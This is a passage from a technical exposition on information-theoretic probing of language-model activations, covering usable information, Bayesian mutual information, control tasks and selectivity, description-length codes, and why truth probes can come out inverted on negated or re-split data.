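Xu and colleagues require the family to include predictors that ignore the activations. A linear probe ignores them when w is zero, and b can then be set so that the probe predicts the overall frequency of true statements. On average, the best probe therefore does at least as well as it would without the activations, so usable information cannot be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, however, that the score for a single example can be, because even the best probe may do worse on that example than if it had ignored the activations.

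For the linear family, the three quantities have a fixed order:

log-loss gain of a trained probe ≤ usable information ≤ representation information

The left-hand gap arises because training may not find the best linear probe, and the right-hand gap because the best predictor may not be linear. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For numerical labels and a suitable family of linear predictors, usable information equals the variance of the label times R², the share of that variance that linear regression explains. With a single activation, R² is the square of the correlation, so it also doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

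### Why usable information can rise through the layers

Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a statement is true exactly when a = b. The pair determines the label, so representation information is 1 bit. But each value of a occurs equally often with true and false statements, and so does each value of b. The best linear probe therefore outputs 0.5 for every statement, and linear usable information is zero.

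Suppose the next layer computes max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b). If a and b are equal, one of the new activations is 2 and the other is 0. If they differ, both are 0. A linear probe can now separate the classes perfectly by adding the two activations and setting its threshold at 1. Linear usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, while representation information has stayed at 1 bit. The new layer merges two of the four possible inputs, but it loses no information about the label because both inputs belong to false statements.

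In an example from Xu and colleagues, someone with unlimited computing power could recover a message from its encrypted version, so both versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. A reader who can't break the code learns the topic only from the decrypted text. Hewitt and colleagues use the same example against the argument that probing is pointless. They conclude that if decryption doesn't increase mutual information, then estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

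Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a similar idea to training data. They define epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset, and argue that deterministic computation can increase it. They study the value of data rather than probes, but they also start from the premise that the amount of information depends on the observer.

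Choi and colleagues saw the effect of a limited family of probes in a speech model with 24 layers. When they trained linear probes to recognise 76 words, the log-loss gain peaked in the middle layers. The gain was higher when they retrained all the later layers together with the probe. They inferred that the later layers still contained much of the information about words, but in a form that a linear probe could not extract. The linear probe's gain had no such peak for phonemes.

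They also proved that if a linear probe can separate two equally common classes with margin d, the estimate can come within e^(−d) nats of the true mutual information. They suggest using this margin to measure how good a representation is. However, d is a gap between the probe's scores, so doubling the probe's weights doubles d. The margin can describe the activations only if one also limits the size of the weights.

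### How many examples the estimate needs

Unlike representation information, usable information can be estimated with a guaranteed limit on the error. Xu and colleagues prove such a limit, which depends on the number of examples, N, and the flexibility of the family. For simple families, it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The guarantee is weak at the scale of many probing experiments. Suppose a researcher has 1,116 statements, as Poulis and colleagues did for training, and restricts the probe's probabilities to between 1% and 99%. At 90% confidence, the part of the limit that does not depend on the family's flexibility is already 0.97 bits, while the label has at most 1 bit of entropy. Lowering that part to 0.1 bits would take about 100,000 statements. In practice, researchers train the probe on one set and report its log-loss gain on another. This avoids rewarding overfitting but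 can underestimate usable information.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the amount of data part of the definition. They imagine an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d of N examples. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between two of the agent's cross-entropies:

I_θ(H→Y|d) = H_θ(Y|d) − H_θ(Y|H,d)

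Here θ stands for the parameters of the agent's beliefs. The agent assigns the probabilities, but the true distribution determines how often each outcome occurs, so mistaken beliefs require extra bits. In one example, two variables are independent, but the agent expects them to match more often than chance. With two classes and before seeing any data, it assigns a probability of 2/3 to a match. The true mutual information is zero, but the Bayesian version is −0.085 bits.

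If the two variables in the example always differ instead, mutual information becomes 1 bit, because either variable determines the other. But the agent still expects a match, so its Bayesian mutual information falls to −0.58 bits. The agent is like an inverted probe, except that it can correct its belief by learning from further examples.

With unlimited data, and under technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches the true mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the true distribution. Otherwise it approaches usable information. Pimentel and Cotterell treat how fast Bayesian mutual information rises as data is added as a measure of how easily one can extract the information. They trained probes on datasets ranging from a single example to a full collection of annotated sentences, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish.

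In English, ALBERT, a variant of BERT, made part-of-speech information easiest to extract. Random word vectors slowly approached fastText as the data grew, which is expected if both identify the word. For dependency labels, the vectors from BERT and its variants gave negative values when there was little data, while those from fastText stayed positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to overfitting, in which probes with many inputs and few examples made confident predictions that were wrong on new words.

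### Choosing the family and the baseline

Usable information depends on the family V, so researchers have to justify their choice of V. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. A high value for the linear family supports the hypothesis that the encoding is roughly linear, but a low value does not rule out other encodings.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) base the family of probes on the network itself. They argue that a probe meant to measure how much information a component could extract should have the same architecture as that component. A linear probe therefore suits a final layer that computes weighted sums and turns them into probabilities. For attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on every other word, they built a probe with the same formula as a head but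 trained its weights to recover the sentence's grammatical tree.

They estimated that an English sentence contains, on average, 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. Their probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from its variant ALBERT and 25.5 from another variant, RoBERTa. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier work, extracted only 23 bits. The 31.2-bit figure is an estimate from a deep network and may be too low, in which case the probes extracted a smaller share of the information than these numbers suggest.

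An untrained network did not give similar results, which is evidence that training makes the trees easier to extract. But when Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's attention heads with their original weights, no single head produced anything close to the trees. It is still unknown whether the heads use the information, though they could.

Hewitt and colleagues address a problem with the common practice of subtracting a probe's performance on word vectors from its performance on a layer's activations. Suppose a layer records only cases where a word has an unusual part of speech, such as "love" used as a verb in a text where it is mostly a noun. A probe on that layer would do worse than one on the word vectors, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

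Conditional probing gives the word vectors to both probes. One probe receives the word vector B together with the activations, and the other receives B together with zeros. The difference in their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(H→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,H)

The result then measures only what the activations add. With the best linear probes, it cannot be negative, since a probe can always give the activations zero weight.

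Hewitt and colleagues applied this method to English text with linear probes. In ELMo, a language model with two layers above its word vectors, ordinary subtraction gave a drop in usable part-of-speech information from 0.20 bits in the lower layer to 0.16 in the upper one, while conditional probing gave a smaller drop, from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its word vectors, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers under ordinary subtraction, but conditional probing showed that the part the word vectors did not supply remained accessible much deeper into the network. For names and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern across layers.

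### Reversing the activations

Suppose that someone multiplies every activation by −1. A linear probe with weights w and constant b gave the original activations h a score of w · h + b. A probe with weights −w and the same constant gives the reversed activations the same score:

(−w) · (−h) + b = w · h + b

Every linear probe on H therefore has a counterpart on −H with identical probabilities and identical losses. The lowest achievable loss must also be the same, so

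I_V(H→Y) = I_V(−H→Y)

The same reasoning covers any invertible linear change to the activations, such as a rotation, because one can undo it in the weights.

The result depends on the family V containing both w and −w. If V allowed only positive weights, an activation that is high for false statements and low for true ones would have no usable information about truth until someone reversed its sign. Ordinary linear probes allow weights of either sign, so their usable information measures how well a direction separates the classes, not which end corresponds to "true".

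### Testing a fixed probe on new data

A probe can score as inverted only once its weights are fixed. Suppose that a researcher trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on another in which the relation between activations and labels is exactly reversed. Wherever the probe used to give the correct label a probability of p, it now gives it 1 − p. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the old and new losses on a statement always add up to at least 2 bits:

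−log₂ p − log₂(1 − p) ≥ 2

Write g for the log-loss gain before the reversal and g′ for the gain after it. The entropy of a two-valued label is at most 1 bit, so

g + g′ ≤ 2H(Y) − 2 ≤ 0

If the gain was positive before the reversal, it must be negative afterward and at least as far from zero, as in the earlier example with gains of +0.53 and −2.00. Retraining the probe on the second dataset removes the reversal, and usable information is the same on both datasets.

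The gain can still be positive when a probe is partially reversed. Choi and colleagues used accuracy to derive limits on the gain, and for two equally common classes the upper limit in bits equals the accuracy as a fraction. A probe that is always wrong must therefore have a negative gain. But a probe that is right on 40% of statements with near certainty, and wrong on the other 60% with only 51% confidence, has a gain of about +0.38 bits.

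A negative gain does not prove that a probe is inverted. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* tested a probe that assumed the activations for each label follow a Gaussian distribution. Given all 768 activations from BERT, its average log-loss gain was −1,067 times the entropy of the label, compared with +0.78 for a linear probe. Yet the Gaussian probe tended to be more accurate than the paper's own probes, whose gains were far higher. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to poor calibration, because the probe gave the correct label an extremely low probability when it was wrong. A signed score such as balanced accuracy can distinguish this case from an inversion.

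Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, use a score of this kind for networks that process recordings of the brain and heart. They wanted to know whether activations reveal how someone made a recording, for example with which device. Their Linear Provenance Information (LPI) is

LPI = (1/N) Σ log₂ [q(u|h) / q₀(u)]

where u is the correct device label, q is the probability from a linear probe and q₀ is the label's slightly smoothed frequency in the training data. It is a log-loss gain measured against those frequencies. They state that LPI is not mutual information, and that a value of zero or below means no gain for this family of probes.

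A negative LPI shows that the trained probe failed, but other linear probes might still succeed if the relation between activations and labels reverses in the test data. Mussabayeva and colleagues calibrate the probe by temperature scaling on validation data, which cannot reverse its answers. An inverted probe could therefore have a negative LPI even though another linear probe would read the test data well.

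They also show how easy it is to overstate the precision of such a score. One of their test sets has 15,312 trials from only four people. Treating the trials as independent would have made the confidence intervals 14 to 31 times too narrow and separated 27 of 28 pairs of models instead of 9.

A high LPI does not show that a diagnosis depends on the recording method, so Mussabayeva and colleagues tested that separately. They trained a linear classifier to make diagnoses from brain recordings in which the diagnosis was associated with the choice of reference electrode. When they reversed only that association in the test data, the classifier's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.22. A classifier trained without the association was unaffected, even though it received the same activations.

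## Experiments with random labels and description length

A probe can score well on grammar by identifying each word and memorising its usual tag. Most occurrences of "table" are nouns, so a probe that labels every one a noun will usually be right, even if the activations contain no grammatical information beyond the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could gain from such memorisation.

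For every distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective in every sentence. The random tags follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by storing a tag for each word, and it has to guess the tags of words that were not in the training set. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

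selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo with about 40,000 English sentences. Accuracies are in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger two could have reached over 92% by memorising alone. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off units during training, lowered the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer to 4.1. Shrinking that probe's hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

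Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags. A linear probe on an untrained network placed above ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, nearly as high as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

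### What high selectivity rules out

A probe with high selectivity did better on the real labels than it could have by memorizing arbitrary ones. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), draws the stronger conclusion that the activations encode the target property. That doesn't follow, because the probe may be reading a different property that correlates with the target.

Suppose the true statements in a dataset mostly mention large cities and the false ones mostly mention small ones. A probe that reads city size would separate true statements from false ones well but do badly on a control task that gives each city a random label, so its selectivity would be high.

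Researchers can rule out a particular correlate by designing the control task around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC still exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the real probes' performance, but there may be other correlates that nobody has thought to control for.

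A probe can also have high selectivity even if the network never uses the concept. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activations and observing what the network does.

Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracted tags by prompting a language model and reached 94.3% on real tags and 74.5% on random ones. Its selectivity was the lowest of the methods compared, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite ranking. The researchers therefore questioned the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Activations that clearly identify each word make random tags easier for any probe to learn.

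### The selectivity of an inverted probe

The inverted truth probe has accuracy 0.1 on a balanced test set, and a control probe trained on random labels might have accuracy 0.5. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, while probes for whether a running count was odd or even were almost perfect on the real labels.

selectivity = 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4

difference in output information = 0.531 − 0 = +0.531 bits

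For the probe with accuracy 0.9, selectivity is +0.4 and the difference in output information is again +0.531 bits. Subtracting a control score does not add a sign to a score that lacks one. A difference in cross-entropy does separate the two probes. If the control probe assigns 0.5 to every label, this difference is the log-loss gain, which is +0.53 bits for the accurate probe and −2.00 bits for the inverted one.

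However, a probe can have negative selectivity without being inverted if the control task is easier than the real one. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. On the untrained network, a probe with one hidden layer got 86.5% right on the real task and 95.5% right on the control task, so its selectivity was −9.0.

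The same caution applies to related scores. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the control error, and interprets a negative value only as worse performance than on the control task. If the formula is applied to error rates, the inverted probe scores 1 − 0.9/0.5 = −0.8. One has to check the accuracy itself to tell whether a negative value reflects inversion.

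### Counting the cost of learning the probe

Selectivity depends heavily on probe size, which Hewitt and Liang adjusted by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that accounts for how hard the probe is to learn.

Voita and Titov imagine that Alice wants to send a list of labels to Bob. Both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. If Bob also had the trained probe, Alice would need −log₂ q(y|h) bits for each label, which adds up to the number of labels times the probe's cross-entropy. Bob does not have the probe, so the codelength must also include the bits needed to convey it to him. Voita and Titov calculate this number of bits in two ways.

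In the variational code, Alice sends the weights. She describes them by a probability distribution β, and she and Bob have agreed beforehand on a default distribution α. The codelength is

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ q_w(y|h)]

where E_β is the average over weights w drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the weights and the second is the cost of the labels. A weight whose exact value matters little can have a broad distribution close to the default, which makes it cheap to send.

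In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on a training procedure, including the random seed, and divide the labels into blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both of them train a probe on that block and get identical results, so Alice can use the probe to encode the second block. They then retrain on both blocks, and so on. With S blocks,

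L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ qᵢ(yⱼ|hⱼ)

Here tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and qᵢ is the probe trained on those labels. The outer sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and the inner sum covers the labels in block i + 1, from j = tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁.

For example, suppose that Alice sends the labels of eight statements in blocks of two, two and four:

| Statements | Labels used for training | Probability of each correct label | Cost in bits |
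|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 × 1 = 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 × 0.322 = 0.64 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.95 | 4 × 0.074 = 0.30 |

The codelength is 2.94 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe. If the probe had learned nothing from the first two statements, the second block would have taken 2 bits and the total would have been 4.30 bits, even with the same final probe. A short codelength therefore requires a probe that learns from few statements and predicts accurately.

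No code can use fewer than H(Y|H) bits per label on average. The saving relative to the entropy of the labels is therefore a lower bound on representation information, as is the log-loss gain.

### Real and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the online codelength for about 950,000 labels, in thousands of bits, and layer 0 stands for ELMo's word vectors:

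| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, the real tags took about 0.10 bits each to encode and the random ones 0.54. The variational code gave a similar pattern, and the method for computing it also removed unnecessary units from the probe. At layer 1, the probe's hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but kept 272 and 260 for the random tags.

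At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the codelength for the random tags was nearly twice as long. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct here and accuracy is not, but the two scores measure different things. Accuracy is correctly higher for random tags because a word's vector fully determines its random tag, whereas its real tag can depend on the sentence. Codelength measures how much the probe has to learn to predict the tags, and it is longer for random tags because no pattern connects one word's tag to another's.

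Codelength was more stable than accuracy in some respects. At layer 0, random tags had higher accuracy than real tags for eight of ten probe sizes, but real tags had the shorter codelength for all ten. The random seed also affected which layer had higher accuracy on real tags. Layer 1 was ahead with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and layer 2 with another (97.48% to 97.38%), but the two layers' codelengths remained clearly different.

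Other results give weaker evidence that codelength is stable across probe sizes. Accuracy on the real tags ranked layer 1 above layer 2 for all ten probe sizes, as codelength did. At layer 1, the online codelength of the real tags stayed between 87,000 and 96,000 bits, but that of the random tags ranged from 477,000 to 790,000 bits. The difference between the two codelengths therefore still depends strongly on probe size.

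Such a subtraction would also reverse the ranking of the layers. Layer 1 has the shorter codelength for real tags, but the gap between random and real tags is larger at layer 2 (602,000 bits against 419,000). Random tags are harder to learn at layer 2, which is also why selectivity favours it. Both rankings are correct, because codelength reflects how easily a probe learns the real tags, while the gap reflects how much harder the random tags are to learn.

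In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a forecasting model to tell high-frequency waves from low-frequency ones. Their control task used a stricter kind of random label, drawn separately for each example, so nothing learned from one block of examples could help predict the next. In the model's four decoder blocks, the online code saved nearly all the bits on real labels. On random labels it saved none, and often used more bits than sending the labels without a probe, because the probe was fitting noise.

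### Random networks

Voita and Titov also tested whether codelength, unlike representation information, distinguishes a trained network from a random one. They kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices, then compared the two networks on seven tasks, including tagging, finding names and identifying which expressions refer to the same thing.

The online codelength was shorter for the trained network than for the random one on every task at both layers. For part-of-speech tags at layer 1, the codelengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The word vectors alone required 462,000 bits, so even random weights made the tags easier to learn by mixing in information from neighbouring words. With the variational code, the one exception was the task of identifying expressions that refer to the same thing, where layer 2 of the random network had the shorter codelength,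 54,300 bits against 56,800.

Accuracy also favoured the trained network in all of these comparisons. For the tags at layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one, so the random network's probe made almost twice as many errors. Accuracy alone was therefore enough to show that the trained network was better, though codelength gives additional evidence about how hard the probe's task was.

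### Renamed labels and reversed blocks

If Alice swaps the labels "true" and "false" throughout the dataset, the codelength stays the same. Bob's first block contains the swapped labels, so the probe learns them. The weights change sign, as they would in ordinary training, and the probability of each correct label stays the same. The variational codelength also stays the same if the default distribution is symmetric around zero, because w and −w then take the same number of bits to encode. With more than two classes, any one-to-one renaming also leaves the codelength unchanged, apart from small differences caused by random starting weights.

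Description length can rise sharply if the relation between activations and labels reverses between blocks. If this happens before the last block in the example with eight statements, the probe gives each correct label in that block a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.95. Encoding the block then takes 4 × 4.32 = 17.29 bits instead of 0.30, and the total rises from 2.94 bits to 19.93, far above the 8 bits needed without a probe.

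The probe also recovers slowly, because the online code keeps the old labels in the training set. After the reversed block, the training set has four statements with the original relation and four with the reversed one. If the activations of true and false statements form two tight clusters, the probe can do no better than assign each label a probability of 0.5, so the next eight labels take 1 bit each to encode. The new relation outnumbers the old only after those eight are added, by 12 to 4, and the probe can then assign it a probability of 0.75.

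Whether codelength reveals a reversal therefore depends on how the researcher arranges the data. Sending one dataset after the other reveals it, while shuffling the two together makes the relation look weak. Computing a separate codelength for each dataset hides the reversal completely, because each probe learns its own direction and both codelengths are short. Even a codelength longer than the one without a probe does not establish a reversal, since Pagani and colleagues got that result from random labels.

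In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used these scores alongside a signed one. They studied methods that highlight the words most responsible for a language model's answer, and asked whether the highlights reveal if the model used a supplied passage or its memory. They measured this with normalised mutual information, and added online codelength because mutual information does not penalise complexity and is prone to overfitting. The two scores showed similar trends.

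Neither score depends on the direction of the relation, so a method that highlighted the passage only when the model ignored it could score as well as one that highlighted it only when the model used it. Sun and colleagues also compared how highly the passage's words ranked when the model used the passage and when it ignored it, a measure that does depend on direction. For two common methods, one based on gradients and one on attention, the difference in ranking was close to zero and often negative.

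### Whether the criteria choose the same probes

Researchers choosing a probe can create a control by replacing the labels with random ones, as selectivity does, or by keeping the labels and replacing the activations with a control representation, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* does. Zhu and Rudzicz argue in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the two criteria are equivalent up to error terms if both use cross-entropy.

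Write C for the random labels. Splitting each cross-entropy into entropy, mutual information and a KL divergence, as before, and subtracting the real one from the control one gives

difference = I(Y;H) − I(C;H) + [H(C) − H(Y)] + KL_C − KL_Y

If the random labels are independent of the activations, I(C;H) is zero. The bracket is a constant, so the difference is I(Y;H) plus a constant and an error that depends on how well the two probes fit. Replacing the activations with a random representation R gives nearly the same expression:

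difference = I(Y;H) − I(Y;R) + KL_R − KL_Y

Here the mutual information I(Y;R) is zero if R is independent of the labels. If the probes fit equally well in each comparison, the KL terms cancel and both criteria measure the information in the representation.

The independence assumption fails for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Their random tag is fixed for each word, and the activations largely identify the word, which is why probes could reach 93% on the random tags. If the activations identify the word completely, they also determine its random tag, so I(C;H) = H(C). Suppose also that the real and random tags have the same entropy. With perfectly fitting probes, the difference would then be

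I(Y;H) − H(Y) = −H(Y|H)

which is never positive. In that case, any positive difference comes entirely from the KL terms, because the probe fits the random tags less well than the real ones. Zhu and Rudzicz treat these terms as errors, but for this kind of control task they are what makes the criterion useful.

Their experiments also give little support to the claim that the criteria agree. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them twice, once by selectivity in accuracy and once by the cross-entropy gain over a random representation. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy within each criterion, but those correlations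 were only 0.06 to 0.18. Some settings, such as a small penalty on large weights, did well on both criteria, but the best probe by one criterion could easily be a poor one by the other.

### Predicting performance on shifted data

Some researchers use description length to judge training data, on the theory that a network that learns more structure will also do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ systematically from the training data. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) constructs a case in which this prediction fails.

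Li trained small language models on two artificial datasets. Each sequence had a long background section, followed by a short one with two symbols and a label. In some sequences, the label showed whether the two symbols belonged to the same group, and in the rest it was random. Dataset A had a highly regular background, but only 10% of its sequences followed this rule. Dataset B had a less regular background, and 95% of its sequences followed the rule.

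The score for learned structure was essentially the negative of the model's lowest loss on held-out sequences, so a model that predicted its own dataset better got a higher score. Li then froze each model and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the labels. The test data had altered backgrounds but kept the rule:

| Run | A's lead in structure score | B's lead in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
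| 1 | 1.24 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.249 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.474 |

A had the higher structure score in all three runs, but in two of them the probe was much more accurate on B's model. When Li gave both datasets the same share of rule-following sequences and left the backgrounds different, A's average lead in structure score was 1.27, but B's lead in accuracy almost disappeared (0.006). When only the rule differed, A no longer had the higher score. These results support Li's explanation that the score mostly reflected the background, which was irrelevant to the probe's task.

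Random labels in most of A's sequences could also have harmed its probe directly. Li therefore repeated the test using only sequences that followed the rule, and B was ahead in all three runs, by 0.015, 0.269 and 0.484. But this left A's probe with roughly 5,000 training sequences and B's with about 47,500, which weakens the comparison. Li also notes that the result varies between runs and comes from one small architecture and artificial data.

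The counterexample does not directly refute Voita and Titov's method. Li's score measures how well a language model predicts whole sequences, whereas codelength measures how easily a probe learns the labels of a task. Regularity in the background would shorten the codelength only if it helped predict those labels. If it helped in the original data, the codelength could be short even though the probe would fail once the background changed.

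## Probes that came out inverted in practice

A probe trained on one set of statements can come out inverted on another, tending to label true statements false and false statements true, so that it does worse than guessing. This has happened to truth probes for several reasons. In some cases, the activations contained everything needed to separate true statements from false ones. In others, the apparent information came from how the researcher divided the data.

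### Splitting a small balanced dataset

Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five of them true, and a researcher randomly picks eight for training and two for testing. If all five true statements land in the training set, they outnumber the false ones five to three. A probe can then lower its loss by treating any mention of India as a sign of truth. But both test statements are false, so the probe gets them wrong. If all five false statements land in the training set, the probe learns the opposite rule and again gets both test statements wrong.

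Of the 45 possible test pairs, 10 contain two true statements, 10 contain two false ones and 25 contain one of each. A probe that uses only the country scores 0% on the 20 pairs with matching labels and 50%, which is chance, on the 25 mixed pairs, so its average accuracy is 28%. If the researcher holds out a single statement instead of a pair, the probe always gets it wrong.

Now suppose that the dataset covers many countries in this way, and that the probe's probability for each country is the share of true statements in its training data. Ties are settled by a coin toss. The scores are then:

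| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Output information | 0.15 bits |
| Log-loss gain | −0.18 bits |

The 0.15 bits are not evidence about the activations. Half the statements about each country are true, so knowing the country doesn't help predict whether a statement is true. On new statements with the same balance, the probe would have 50% accuracy and no output information. Output information can exceed representation information here because the probe's answers depend on the training labels as well as the activations. Those labels affect the probe's weights, and because the dataset has a fixed number of true statements, they also partly determine the test labels.

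This problem can arise in common probing setups. With 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, an 80% split leaves 2,400 statements for training. If the model has 5,120 activations per token, the probe has more weights than training statements, so it can fit the accidental surpluses of many countries at once. This can happen even if the network doesn't represent truth, because even a network with random weights usually produces different activations for "India" and "Peru".

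The effect shrinks as the number of statements per country grows. With 300 statements about India, 150 of them true, the same rule would average about 45% accuracy instead of 28%. The researcher can also hold out whole countries, so that no surplus carries over from training to testing. Sampling both sets with replacement also removes the link between their totals, but the same statement can then appear in both, which rewards memorisation.

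*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers on the wording of published truth datasets, without any activations. On random splits, the classifiers scored 0.46 on statements about cities and 0.45 on the negated versions. Both scores are slightly below chance, as one would expect from this effect, but they could also be sampling noise.

Accuracy fell more, to 0.35, when Garg trained a classifier on the plain city statements and tested it on the negated ones. The negated dataset repeats every pair of city and country with "not" inserted and the opposite label. A classifier that has memorised the label "true" for Paris and France will therefore be wrong about "The city of Paris is not in France". The linear classifier memorised little and stayed near chance, at 0.47.

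### Negated statements

Truth probes also fail on negation for reasons other than memorisation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace the problem to a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained only on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it did not generalise to negated statements, and concluded that it had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

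Bürger and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Setting p to +1 and −1 gives the average difference between true and false statements:

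affirmative: 2(t_G + t_P)

negated: 2(t_G − t_P)

They estimated both vectors by least squares from LLaMA3-8B's activations, using six topics and testing each time on a topic left out of training. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC along t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral families.

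The formula also predicts when a probe will come out inverted. If a researcher subtracts the average activations of false affirmative statements from those of true ones, the probe's weights are proportional to t_G + t_P. Its average score for true negated statements, minus its average score for false ones, is then proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones on average. If the two vectors are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, the ranking is inverted. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves weights proportional to t_G.

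Consider a probe that reads only t_P, separates the classes perfectly and always assigns 0.9 to its answer. Its scores depend on which statements the test set includes:

| Test statements | Accuracy | Output information | Log-loss gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1 | 1 bit | +0.85 bits |
| Negated | 0 | 1 bit | −2.32 bits |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.5 | 0 bits | −0.74 bits |

Output information is perfect on each half but zero on the mixed set. Someone who knows whether each statement contains "not" can recover every label from the probe's answers, but the answers alone carry no information about the labels in the mixed set. A researcher who tests the two halves separately and reports only output information would conclude that the probe works on both.

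Garg compared the accuracy of published difference-of-averages probes with that of the classifiers that see only the wording. In the table, the number in brackets is the output information in bits that each accuracy would imply if the errors were equally common in both classes:

| Training and test statements | Wording only | Llama-2-13B probe | Llama-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than", then "smaller than" | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.07 (0.63) | 0.55 (0.01) |
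| Cities, then negated cities | 0.35 (0.07) | 0.75 (0.19) | 0.37 (0.05) |

In the first row, output information is higher for the 13B probe, which is almost always wrong, than for the 70B probe, and it is highest for the classifier that was given no activations. Wording alone predicts 99% of the labels in the "larger than" dataset, presumably because a statement that begins with a big number is usually true. In the "smaller than" dataset, the same cue predicts the wrong label. The 13B probe's output carries 0.63 bits of information about the labels, but all of it may come from where the numbers appear in the sentence.

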